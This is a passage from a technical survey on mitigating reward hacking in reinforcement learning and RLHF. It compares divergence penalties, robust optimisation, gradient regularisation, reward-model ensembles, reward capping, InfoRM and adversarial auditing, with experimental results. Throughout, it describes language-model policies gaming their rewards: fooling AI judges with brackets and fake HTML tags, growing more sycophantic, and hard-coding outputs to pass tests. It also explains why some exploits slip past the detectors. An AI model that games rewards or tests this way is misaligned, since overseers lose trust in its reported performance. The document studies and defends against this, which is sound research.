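A perfectly correlated proxy needs no penalty, and a weaker one needs a λ closer to σ. For the toy assistant, λ is about 0.19, and the policy that maximises the objective gives 95% good answers, 5% exploits and no poor ones. Its true reward is 0.95, while no setting of the KL penalty gets above 0.64. The two penalties produce different policies even at a similar distance from the reference policy. The chi-squared policy is 0.80 nats away, about as far as the KL-penalised policy at β = 1, whose true reward is only 0.60.

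The theorem does not guarantee improvement. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a task in which some policy beats the reference policy on both rewards, yet no policy makes the bound positive. Training on the bound would then leave the policy unchanged, which at least avoids reward hacking.

The guarantee also depends on knowing r, which engineers can estimate only by labelling a sample of reference outputs with their true reward. A sample of 100 answers from the toy assistant would probably contain no exploit. The estimate of r would then be exactly 1, the formula would remove the penalty by setting λ to zero, and training would turn every answer into an exploit.

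### Rare outputs made common

Suppose the reference policy gives some answer with probability p, and training raises this to q. The answer adds q log(q/p) to the KL divergence and q²/p to the chi-squared divergence. If p is one in a million and q is one in a hundred, it adds 0.09 nats to KL and 100 to chi-squared. If the answer had started out ten times rarer, it would add only another 0.02 nats to KL, but ten times as much to chi-squared. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that as an answer becomes more common than it was, the KL penalty grows linearly in the log-ratio of the two probabilities, while the chi-squared penalty grows exponentially.

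This closes the loophole behind catastrophic Goodhart, in which a policy gains a large amount of proxy reward at almost no KL. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, raising the threshold for extreme answers from 1,000 to 1,000,000 made the KL cost almost vanish, but it raises the chi-squared cost from about 100,000 to 100 million. By the Cauchy–Schwarz step above, the proxy reward can never gain more than σ√χ², so a limit on chi-squared also limits the gain whenever the proxy's variance is finite. (Chi-squared is also the variance of the probability ratio under the reference policy, which matters when estimating a policy's performance from logged data.)

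The chi-squared penalty is just as severe for good answers. Raising the probability of a correct solution from one in a million to one in two gives a chi-squared divergence of about 250,000, so a coefficient that blocks rare exploits may also keep the model from learning rare correct solutions.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang et al., 2024) also proposes a chi-squared penalty for language models, in a method that resembles DPO. Laidlaw and colleagues, whose own experiments train policies with reinforcement learning, describe that work as primarily theoretical.

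### Small changes that add up

The usual KL penalty compares the probabilities that two policies give to each action in each situation. In a task with many steps, two policies can be similar by this measure and still reach very different situations.

In one of the test tasks, the policy decides how much insulin to give simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, using a simulator that extends one approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. The true reward is a standard measure of health risk, while the proxy prioritises the cost of insulin. A policy trained on the proxy may be only a little more likely than the reference policy to give a slightly smaller dose, but the shortfall accumulates and the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. An action penalty misses this harm because it compares the doses, which are similar, so the penalty has to compare glucose levels instead.

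An occupancy measure records how often a policy visits each situation and takes each action there, giving less weight to later steps. Comparing the occupancy measures of two policies therefore reveals differences in the situations they reach.

Suppose that at every step, the reference policy has a 1% chance of taking an action that permanently breaks a machine, and a new policy has a 2% chance. The KL divergence between their action probabilities is only 0.004 nats per step, but the machine lasts 50 steps on average instead of 100. If the chances are 0.1% and 0.2%, the divergence per step is about ten times smaller, and the new policy still halves the machine's life. Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that action penalties give no general guarantee. Their proof covers a broad family of divergences, including KL and chi-squared, and any rule for scaling the penalty.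 For each combination, they construct a task in which some policy improves the penalised score but earns less true reward than the reference policy.

For a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, the two kinds of penalty are the same, because the policy's actions do not affect which prompt comes next. For KL, they are also the same when each token counts as a separate action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. They differ when the environment responds unpredictably, which Laidlaw and colleagues expected to happen with agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

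Occupancy measures are harder to work with because no formula gives them directly. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, a discriminator, to tell which policy a situation and action came from. A perfectly trained discriminator's output equals the log-ratio of the two occupancy measures. Their algorithm, occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), alternates between training the discriminator and training the policy with PPO on a reward that includes the estimated penalty. Chi-squared exponentiates the discriminator's output, so the estimates can become very large. The researchers therefore clip the penalty, since numerical errors stopped the training without clipping.

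### Results in five environments

The experiments cover the traffic, insulin and RLHF tasks and two others. In one, a policy sets lockdown rules in a simulated pandemic, and the proxy leaves out the political cost. In the other, a robot waters tomatoes on a small grid, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, which makes every tomato look watered.

The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds, with traffic and insulin in thousands. Higher is better. Each penalty's result is for the best of several strengths tested.

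| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | RLHF | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Actions, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Actions, chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| Situations, KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| Situations, chi-squared | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
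| Situations and actions, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Situations and actions, chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

In the pandemic and insulin tasks, action penalties prevented the collapse but did not improve on the reference policy. (KL was 0.06 better in the pandemic task, about one standard deviation across seeds.) Occupancy penalties improved on the reference policy in both tasks. In the insulin task, they recovered most of the gain from training on the true reward.

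The choice of divergence usually mattered less. When the penalty compared situations and actions together, chi-squared beat KL in all four simulators, but the gap was large only in the tomato task. When it compared situations alone, KL did better in two of the four. Some failures don't show up in the median. In the traffic task, KL on situations alone had a median of −1.34 but a standard deviation of 22.6 across seeds, so at least one run must have gone badly wrong.

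In RLHF, chi-squared's advantage over KL is more in reliability than in median win rate. Laidlaw and colleagues tried nine strengths of each penalty. Chi-squared beat the reference policy at five strengths, spanning a hundredfold range, and KL did so at two. They also had GPT-4o-mini compare answers from the trained and starting policies. At the best strengths, the median win rate was 52.8% with chi-squared and 51.5% with KL. The five chi-squared runs all fell between 52% and 54%, whereas one KL run ended at 12%.

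Three features of these experiments limit what we can conclude. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best penalty strengths using the true reward, which engineers cannot do in practice. The occupancy penalties depend on a discriminator's estimates. The "true" reward in the RLHF task is only another reward model, with 8 billion parameters, while the proxy has 70 million. Laidlaw and colleagues left out the comparison with training on this true reward because they found that a policy could hack it too.

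### Training against the worst plausible reward

If all we know about the true reward is its correlation with the proxy, many different reward functions could be the true one. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. In this max–min problem, an imaginary adversary picks the reward function that gives the current policy the lowest score, and training improves the policy on that function.

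The adversary's best choice has an exact formula. Let a be the proxy's gain in standard deviations. The true gain, in standard deviations, is then at least

$$r\,a - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - a^2}$$

Every possible true reward is r times the proxy plus a part unrelated to the proxy. The first term is the gain the proxy part guarantees, and the second is the most the unrelated part can lose. A policy that raises the proxy by a must have a chi-squared divergence of at least a², and only the excess over a² can lower the true reward through the unrelated part.

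This guarantee is never weaker than the one from Laidlaw and colleagues, since it is the exact worst case. For the three toy policies above, it gives +0.23, +0.20 and −0.95, which match the actual gains. They match because, with only three kinds of answer, just two reward functions have the right correlation, and the true one is the worse of the two for these policies. The best max–min policy for the toy assistant gives 98.8% good answers and 1.2% exploits, compared with 95% and 5% for the earlier penalty.

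Liu and colleagues compared their method with ORPO in the same five environments and report better worst-case rewards and competitive true rewards. Their method optimises the worst case, so it should do well on that measure, and their second test is more informative. They drew 1,000 possible reward functions at each of several correlations and scored the trained policies on all of them. In the traffic and pandemic tasks, the max–min policies had the highest average score and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations.

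They also found that ORPO's discriminator gave poor estimates because it received only a few updates in each round of training, and the policy still visited situations that the reference policy never reached. Training the discriminator for longer made such visits much rarer and improved ORPO's worst-case reward. But better estimates need a lot of data. The part of their error bound that depends on sample size is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving that part takes 16 times as many samples.

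The new method also has no limit on the worst case in situations that the reference policy never visits, because the correlation doesn't constrain rewards there. Liu and colleagues left runs that entered these situations out of the worst-case average and reported how often such runs occurred. They found none in the pandemic and insulin tasks, but caution that the discriminator may have missed rare events.

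A variant of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as commuting time and acceleration. The adversary can then change only the weights, and the weights it chooses show which features the policy is neglecting. This variant did well when the assumption held, but did worse when the true reward included features missing from training.

Both versions still require choosing r in advance. Liu and colleagues criticise the ORPO experiments for choosing r by true reward. They instead chose the r that gave the best worst-case reward, and the chosen values of r ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r, and that when r is unknown, it is unclear which worst case is the meaningful one.

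### Flat and sharp rewards

All the penalties so far are meant to keep the policy where the proxy is known to work. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proposes looking for signs that the proxy is wrong where the policy is now. It assumes that similar answers should have similar true rewards. If adding a few brackets to an answer makes its score jump, the score before or after the jump is probably wrong.

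Suppose the true rewards of two similar answers can differ by at most 0.2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person would then prefer either one at most 55% of the time. If the reward model scores them 5 points apart, it predicts that a person would prefer the higher-scoring one 99.3% of the time. The paper proves that the reward model's prediction error grows with the size of such discrepancies and with how often the policy produces these pairs.

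Gradient regularisation makes these pairs less likely. The policy gradient is the direction in which changing the model's parameters raises the average score fastest, and its length measures how steep that rise is. The method subtracts a multiple of the squared length from the training objective, which favours flat regions, where small changes to the parameters barely affect the score. Under the paper's assumptions, a policy in a flat region rarely produces similar answers with very different scores. Those assumptions include actions that vary continuously, so the proof does not cover text. The evidence for using the method on language models comes from experiments.

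In practice, the algorithm computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, computes the gradient again and uses the difference between the two. In one experiment this lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the answers.

**Reference resets.** The paper first tested the idea on an existing technique that replaces the reference policy with the current policy at regular intervals. In a summarisation task judged by a gold reward model, resets beat every fixed KL penalty tried on a model with 1 billion parameters, raising its win rate against human-written summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%. Resets also gave large gains for two of the other three models, but the fourth scored 82.0% with them and 82.5% without. In theory, resets should have made hacking worse, because if each round of training reaches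 its optimum, two rounds at β = 1 produce the same policy as one round at β = 0.5, the value at which the toy assistant collapsed.

The paper attributes these gains to flatness. After each reset, the gradient grew and then shrank, and as it shrank, the reward model became more accurate on the policy's own answers. This correlation alone does not prove that flatness caused the improvement.

The next experiments compared explicit gradient regularisation with the alternatives on general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences for training the reward models and judged the final answers against reference answers. The table shows win rates for three sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of open language models, with the strength of each method tuned separately.

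| Training | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularisation | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularisation performed best at every model size, but it beat KL by a wide margin only on the largest model. Resets did not consistently beat an ordinary KL penalty here. When the researchers repeated the whole procedure for the middle-sized model with new reward models, gradient regularisation helped most when the reward model was weak. With the most accurate reward model, resets did slightly better.

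The differences were larger when a language model was the judge. The researchers trained two models on school-level maths problems, using either an exact checker or an AI judge with 1.5 billion parameters. The judge saw the correct answer and gave a score from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved.

| Training | Checker, 0.5 billion | Checker, 1.5 billion | AI judge, 0.5 billion | AI judge, 1.5 billion |
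|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularisation | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without regularisation, training with the AI judge cut the larger model's accuracy from 37.5% to 1.9%. In the smaller model's runs, answers filled up with brackets and invented HTML tags that fooled the judge. The gradient's norm grew as the hacking began, so it might also serve as a warning sign. With the exact checker, gradient regularisation raised the accuracy of both models. The KL penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy, which is consistent with the case for dropping the penalty when training with an exact checker.

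### When a flat optimum is wrong

A reward model can also be wrong over a wide, flat region. Suppose it gives the same high score to every confident-sounding answer, true or false. Changing a few words would not alter the score, so a policy that gave only confident falsehoods would be in a flat region. The researchers acknowledge that in such a case, gradient regularisation could even cause reward hacking and the length of the gradient would be misleading. They did not observe this in their experiments and say they know of no reward with this property.

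A simpler reason why a small gradient doesn't rule out reward hacking is that training relies on differences between scores. Once every answer earns the same score, the gradient is zero, whether the answers are all correct or all exploits. A growing gradient may be a sign that hacking is under way, but the gradient can be just as small after a policy has finished learning an exploit as after it has learned the task.

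Sharp changes in reward can also be correct. In arithmetic, changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong, so nearly identical answers can deserve very different scores. The paper addresses this by measuring similarity by meaning, but acknowledges that the true reward in reasoning tasks may still not be smooth.

Moya and colleagues' argument about two worlds applies to gradient regularisation because the method uses only the policy and its scores. The method can therefore favour correct answers only if exploits tend to have sharper scores. The chi-squared bound avoids this problem because r carries information about the true reward and would differ between the two worlds. That information has to come from labels, including labels for the rare outputs that training will later make common.

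## Can the reward itself be made harder to exploit?

The penalties discussed so far leave the reward model's faults in place and try to keep the policy away from them. Engineers can also change the score itself by combining several reward models, limiting the effect of extreme scores, or looking inside the reward model for signs of an exploit. All of these have reduced reward hacking in experiments. But each relies on a detectable sign, such as disagreement between models or an unusually high score, and some exploits produce no such sign.

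### Combining several reward models

If several reward models make different mistakes, an answer that fools one of them probably won't fool the rest. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways of turning the scores of k reward models into one:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i, \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i r_i, \qquad R_{\text{var}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_i (r_i - R_{\text{mean}})^2$$

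Under the worst-case rule, an exploit earns a high score only if every model scores it highly. The variance rule takes the mean score and subtracts a penalty when the models' scores differ.

Suppose five reward models score the toy assistant's answers, and all of them give a good answer a score of 1. The table shows the combined scores for λ = 0.5 when either one model or all five wrongly give the exploit answer a score of 6 instead of 0.

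| Rule | Good answer | Exploit, one model wrong | Exploit, all five wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1.2 | 6 |
| Worst case | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Mean minus variance penalty | 1 | −1.7 | 6 |

If only one of the five models is faulty, the mean still gives the exploit a slightly higher score than a good answer. But the lead is smaller, so exploits outnumber good answers only when β falls below about 0.03, instead of 0.8. The other two rules remove the lead. If all five models share the fault, their scores don't diverge, so none of the three rules helps.

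Coste and colleagues used the gold-model set-up that Gao and colleagues introduced in 2022. Their gold reward model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 1.4 billion and the proxy reward models up to 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five models, trained on the same data with different random seeds. In some runs the researchers flipped 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement between human judges.

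With best-of-n sampling, up to n = 12,500, ensembles of 44-million-parameter models raised the final gold score by about 30% over single models, and by about 75% when labels were noisy. The worst-case and variance rules showed no over-optimisation, but using the mean led to over-optimisation when labels were noisy. With PPO, the two conservative rules reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty (β = 0.01) to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

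This design probably makes ensembles look better than they would with human labels. If people tend to prefer long answers, five models trained on their choices will all learn to favour length. Here the gold model both supplied the labels and scored the results, so any such bias counted as correct. The flipped labels were random, so they contained no pattern for the models to learn.

### Errors that all the models share

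Results were less favourable with human preferences. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied how much reward models differ when they are trained on the same data. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each of three tasks, producing 25 reward models per task at each size.

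The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. On Reddit summaries, the smallest models averaged 65.8% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The 25 models diverged once optimisation began. When one model picked the best of several answers, models from other pretraining runs scored that answer much lower than it did, while models from the same run also overrated it. Two models from different pretraining runs disagreed about the best of 16 answers more than half the time. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement, particularly with a weak KL penalty.

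Ensembles can use disagreement among their members, so it matters how those members were trained. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs did better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both did better than single reward models. They judged the results with a larger reward model, but it had been trained on the same preference data and might make errors similar to the ensembles', so they added a prompted language model, PaLM 2, as a second judge.

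Even the more varied ensembles did not stop reward hacking. Policies trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality became too wordy, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats. The reward models in an ensemble had all learned the same association from the same preferences, so they all gave these outputs high scores. In one example, every model gave a high score to a long reply that did not answer the question.

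Researchers disagree about the best rule for combining scores. Eisenstein and colleagues found that taking the lowest score worked less well than taking the mean, the median or the mean minus one standard deviation. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) argues for the lowest score because it is simple and handles uncertainty better. Taking the lowest score can fail because Bradley–Terry training fixes only the gaps between scores for the same prompt. One model may therefore score every answer to a prompt 3 points lower than the others do, and the lowest score would then always come from that model. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this by adding a term to the training objective that keeps the sum of the two scores in each pair of answers close to zero.

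Ensembles also need extra memory and computation, so *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) tries to measure uncertainty with only one reward model. *Scalable Ensembling* attaches several small output layers to one shared network. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews other ways to save memory and computation, such as averaging the parameters of several models into one, and cites a comparison in which ensembles using LoRA, a method that trains small add-on matrices, resisted hacking better than ensembles of output layers. But ensemble members that share most of their parameters may also share more errors, as the pretraining experiment suggests.

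Ensembles helped in a more recent test but were far from sufficient. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, averaged the scores of several reward models while training Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Ordinary PPO made the model more sycophantic, meaning it more often abandoned a correct answer when the user disagreed. Averaging removed about half of this increase, but only about a third of the increase in programs that gamed their tests. The ensemble used the mean, which had failed under noisy labels in 2023, so a more conservative rule might have done better.

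### Capping and rescaling the score

Training often favours an exploit because it scores far higher than any honest answer. Capping the score removes any gain from exceeding the cap, and also rules out the heavy-tailed reward errors discussed earlier.

If we cap the toy assistant's scores at 1, good answers still score 1 and poor ones 0, but exploits now score 1 instead of 6. At β = 0.5, the best policy gives 87.9% good answers, 11.9% poor ones and 0.2% exploits. Without the cap, it gave 97.5% exploits. Weakening the penalty further no longer causes a collapse, because good answers and exploits have the same score and the best policy keeps them at their original ratio of about 500 to 1. Exploits never exceed 0.2%, however weak the penalty is.

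The cap works here because exploits were rare to begin with. With the cap, an exploit earns as much reward as a good answer. Training would therefore reinforce a common exploit along with good answers, just as it reinforces hacks that a faulty checker accepts.

An engineer also has to know where to set the cap. A cap of 3 would leave the exploit 2 points ahead of a good answer. If the cap is too low, adequate and excellent answers would get the same score.

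Smooth rescaling avoids a sharp cut-off. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* passes the score through the logistic function S(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), after subtracting the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. With M reference answers, the new reward is

$$r_{\text{new}}(x,y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} S\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_m)\big)$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, each term is the predicted probability that a person would prefer the policy's answer to that reference answer, so the paper calls the method preference as reward. Because the terms are probabilities, the reward never exceeds 1.

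Subtracting the reference score alone would change little, because it lowers the score of every answer to a prompt by the same amount, which cancels in the formula for the best policy. The subtraction matters when the result is then passed through a logistic function. Raising the input from 0 to 1 increases the output by 0.23, but raising it from 5 to 6 increases it by only 0.004. If all answers to an easy prompt scored around 5, their outputs would be nearly the same. Subtracting a reference score first moves them back to the steep part of the curve, where differences between answers have a larger effect on the output.

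A related transform takes the logarithm of S. This log-sigmoid reward has an upper limit of 0 but no lower limit, so it still separates bad answers from terrible ones while shrinking the differences between high-scoring answers.

The next table applies these transforms to the toy assistant, with a reference score of 0.5 for the last two. The final column gives the highest true reward across all settings of the KL penalty.

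| Reward | Lead of good over poor | Lead of exploit over good | Highest true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 1 | 5 | 0.64 |
| Capped at 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.81 |
| Logistic function | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Log-sigmoid | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| Capped at 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.998 |

Rescaling helps by shrinking the exploit's lead relative to the difference between good and poor answers. The exploit keeps some lead in every row except the last, so a weak enough penalty still produces a policy that gives almost nothing but exploits. The ranking of the two smooth transforms depends on the reference score, so it is not a general result.

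Capping the reward can't stop exploits that score no higher than genuine answers. Beigi and colleagues examined answers that a reward model had scored above 0.85. In this range, they found 32 genuine answers and 74 exploits for sycophancy, and 2 genuine answers and 303 exploits for coding. The scores of the two groups overlapped heavily, so no cap could have separated them.

### A reward model that discards information

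Another approach is to stop the reward model from learning accidental patterns, such as a link between length and quality. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, do this by restricting how much the model can retain about an answer. Their reward model, InfoRM, first compresses the prompt and answer into a vector h of 128 or 256 numbers, with some random noise, and then computes the score g(h) from that vector. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, training maximises

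$$\log S\big(g(h_w) - g(h_l)\big) - \kappa \sum_{i \in \{w,l\}} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(h \mid x, y_i) \,\|\, N(0, I)\big)$$

The first term is high when the model predicts people's choices. The second, weighted by κ, penalises the information the vector carries about the answer. This penalty is zero if every answer produces the same standard normal distribution N(0, I) over vectors, because the vector then contains no information about the answer. Any departure from that distribution is penalised, so the model should keep only details that help predict preferences.

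This should remove accidental patterns, but it can't remove a bias people really have. If judges consistently favour flattery, flattery predicts their choices, so the training objective favours keeping it.

Miao and colleagues also noticed that bad answers produced by reinforcement learning tended to have unusual vectors. To measure this, they computed the mean μ and covariance Σ of the vectors for the starting policy's answers, and then the Mahalanobis distance of each new answer:

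$$D_M(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)}$$

This distance measures a deviation relative to the usual spread in its direction. If ordinary answers have a standard deviation of about 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a deviation of 1 is unremarkable in the first direction but ten standard deviations in the second. During training, the researchers subtract a multiple of this distance from the reward. Under simplifying assumptions, including a score that is linear in the vector, they prove that subtracting this penalty is equivalent to training against the worst reward function still compatible with the preference data. The method resembles the max–min training described earlier, but its penalty applies to each answer separately and does not restrict token probabilities.

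The experiments used four open language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared each pair of answers in both orders. For Llama 2, the table shows how often policies trained with InfoRM and the distance penalty won and lost against seven alternatives. The remaining comparisons were ties. "Harmlessness" covers prompts meant to draw out harmful answers.

| Opponent | Helpfulness: win | Helpfulness: lose | Harmlessness: win | Harmlessness: lose |
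|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 59.8% | 10.9% | 65.8% | 6.4% |
| Ordinary reward model, KL penalty | 66.3% | 9.6% | 42.8% | 16.1% |
| Ensemble, mean | 50.9% | 13.6% | 57.2% | 10.5% |
| Ensemble, worst case | 45.5% | 16.7% | 51.3% | 14.9% |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | 50.3% | 15.9% | 56.5% | 10.8% |
| InfoRM, no penalty | 28.2% | 24.2% | 39.2% | 16.3% |
| InfoRM, KL penalty | 57.0% | 13.0% | 30.0% | 24.2% |

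InfoRM combined with the distance penalty won more often than it lost against every opponent. On helpfulness, most of the benefit came from InfoRM, since adding the penalty made little difference. The penalty mattered more on harmlessness prompts, where InfoRM alone still showed some reward hacking. On those prompts, InfoRM alone lost more often than it won against an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty, both with Llama 3 (27.3% losses to 25.1% wins) and with Qwen 2.5 (37.8% to 29.7%).

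These results also provide a later comparison of the ensemble rules. The worst-case ensemble was the strongest of the three opponents on Llama 2, but the mean was clearly the strongest on Mistral and Qwen. No rule seems to be best for every model.

### Exploits that look ordinary

The same distance can also be used to detect hacking. If the starting policy's vectors follow a normal distribution, their squared distances follow a chi-squared distribution (unrelated to the chi-squared penalty). Miao and colleagues flag an answer if a distance at least as large as its own would occur less than 1% of the time under that distribution. They measure the severity of hacking by the share of answers flagged.

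In experiments, this share stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. On all 15 datasets and for all four language models, answers that GPT-4 had labelled as hacked had much larger distances than normal answers. Simpler distances did not separate the two groups, and neither did vectors taken from an ordinary reward model. On two datasets, stopping training when the share rose gave better policies than a KL penalty did.

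However, GPT-4 was instructed to label an answer as hacked only if it was repetitive, refused a harmless request or wandered off topic. These faults are all easy to notice. The experiments do not show whether the alarm would detect a confident falsehood or a flattering answer.

We can estimate what it would miss. Suppose a fraction p of the starting policy's answers share some trait. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squared distance between the average vector of those answers and the overall average is at most (1 − p)/p. The toy assistant's exploit has p = 0.001, which gives a limit of 999. An exploit that rare could stand out clearly if the vector captures what is unusual about it.

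A common trait is much harder for the alarm to detect. In the tests by Beigi and colleagues, the starting version of Llama 3.1 gave in to mistaken users 34.1% of the time, and ordinary PPO raised this to 67.6%. With p = 0.341, the trait can add at most 1.9 to the squared distance. That hardly matters for a vector of 128 numbers, where the average squared distance is 128 and the alarm threshold is about 168. If the answers otherwise varied as before, the alarm would flag about 1.4% of them even if every answer had the trait, compared with 1% at the start. The alarm tests each answer separately, and sycophantic answers were already common before PPO, so it barely responds when the policy gives them more often.

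InfoRM's compression can also hide an exploit. If the difference between a true claim and a convincing false one did not help predict people's choices, training encourages InfoRM to discard it, and the two answers may then have nearly the same vector and score. Conversely, a policy that learns a legitimate new way to solve problems may trigger a false alarm.

### Training one policy to find the exploits

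Waiting for an exploit to look unusual leaves the search to the policy in training. Beigi and colleagues instead train a separate policy, the Hacker, to look for exploits before the real training begins. A second network, the Auditor, learns to recognise what the Hacker finds. It reads the activations in the reward model's last hidden layer, which contain more information than the final score, and outputs a probability A that an answer is genuine. The Hacker's reward is

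$$r(x,y) + \lambda_A \log A(x,y)$$

with a KL penalty to keep its answers readable. The logarithm is close to zero when the Auditor trusts an answer and strongly negative when it doesn't, so the Hacker must find answers that score well and also escape detection. The two take turns to improve, and the researchers keep old exploits in a buffer so that the Auditor continues to recognise them.

The Auditor needs examples of genuine answers and of exploits. For genuine answers, the researchers take human-preferred answers and check them against a measure of real success on the task. For exploits, they choose Hacker answers that meet two conditions. The answer must score higher than the human-preferred one, and the direction from the rejected answer to it in the reward model's activations must differ from the direction to the preferred answer. Some of these answers may not be exploits, because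 a Hacker answer could be better than the preferred one in a new way.

Once the Auditor is ready, the researchers freeze it and train the real policy on

$$r_{\text{gated}}(x,y) = r(x,y) \times A(x,y)^\gamma$$

In a test on 1,000 high-scoring answers, the reward model gave genuine answers an average score of 0.91 and exploits 0.89. The Auditor gave them 0.89 and 0.21. With γ = 2, a genuine answer with these average scores would keep a reward of 0.72, while an exploit would keep 0.04. Unlike a cap, this adjustment puts the exploit below the genuine answer.

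Beigi and colleagues compared their method with several others on three language models. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1. GPT-4 judged which programs gamed their tests, for example by hard-coding the expected outputs. The last column shows how many programs passed tests the policy had not seen.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Answer length (tokens) | Programs gaming tests | Programs passing hidden tests |
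|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Ensemble, mean | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| InfoRM | 43.7% | 65.2 | 206 | 36.1% | 36.0% |
| Reward model retrained on Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

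The Auditor almost eliminated the increase in sycophancy and kept nearly all of the gain in helpfulness, while the other defences lost a substantial part of that gain. With GPT-4o as the judge, its answers also beat the starting policy's more often than any other method's did. Test-gaming was harder to suppress and, at 18.4%, was still nearly five times as common as before training.

Much of the improvement came from finding the exploits. Relative to ordinary PPO, just retraining the reward model on the Hacker's answers achieved more than three-quarters of the Auditor's reduction in sycophancy and almost two-thirds of its reduction in test-gaming. InfoRM also reduced all three problems more than the ensemble did, which gives it some support from outside the group that developed it.

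Beigi and colleagues describe true performance under ordinary PPO as collapsing below that of the starting policy, but in their table of coding results, ordinary PPO passes more hidden tests than the starting policy. The two results may rest on different measures. If passing hidden tests is the true reward, however, the table does not show reward hacking in the strict sense used here.

The Auditor was much weaker on kinds of exploit it had not trained on. Its accuracy is given here as the chance that it ranks a random genuine answer above a random exploit, so guessing scores 0.5. An Auditor trained on either sycophancy or excessive length scored between 0.75 and 0.77 on the other. Scores fell to between 0.55 and 0.62 when either training or testing involved code. The habit of exploiting a reward transferred more readily. A Hacker trained only to game coding tests also became more sycophantic,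 with a sycophancy rate of 58.7% compared with 36.2%.

The gated reward is also still a proxy. Because the Auditor stays frozen during the final training, a policy could in principle find answers that fool both the Auditor and the reward model. Beigi and colleagues argue that this is unlikely because the Auditor has already faced a stronger adversary, the Hacker, but a longer or more capable search might find answers that the Hacker missed. Updating the Auditor during the final training would not necessarily solve the problem. Wang and colleagues warn that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often end up with shared blind spots.

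Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not catch failures that come from the preference data itself. It also requires access to the reward model's activations, which outsiders rarely have. Their related method, *IR3* (2026), works without the original reward model. It compares answers from before and after training, fits a new reward function that explains the difference, and splits that function into separate features. The researchers flag features that contribute unusually strongly to known examples of hacking, and can then remove or penalise them in further training. They report identifying such features with more than 90% precision. But the method requires examples of the hacking, so it is better suited to repairing a known fault than to discovering a new one.

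## What does clipping the updates limit?

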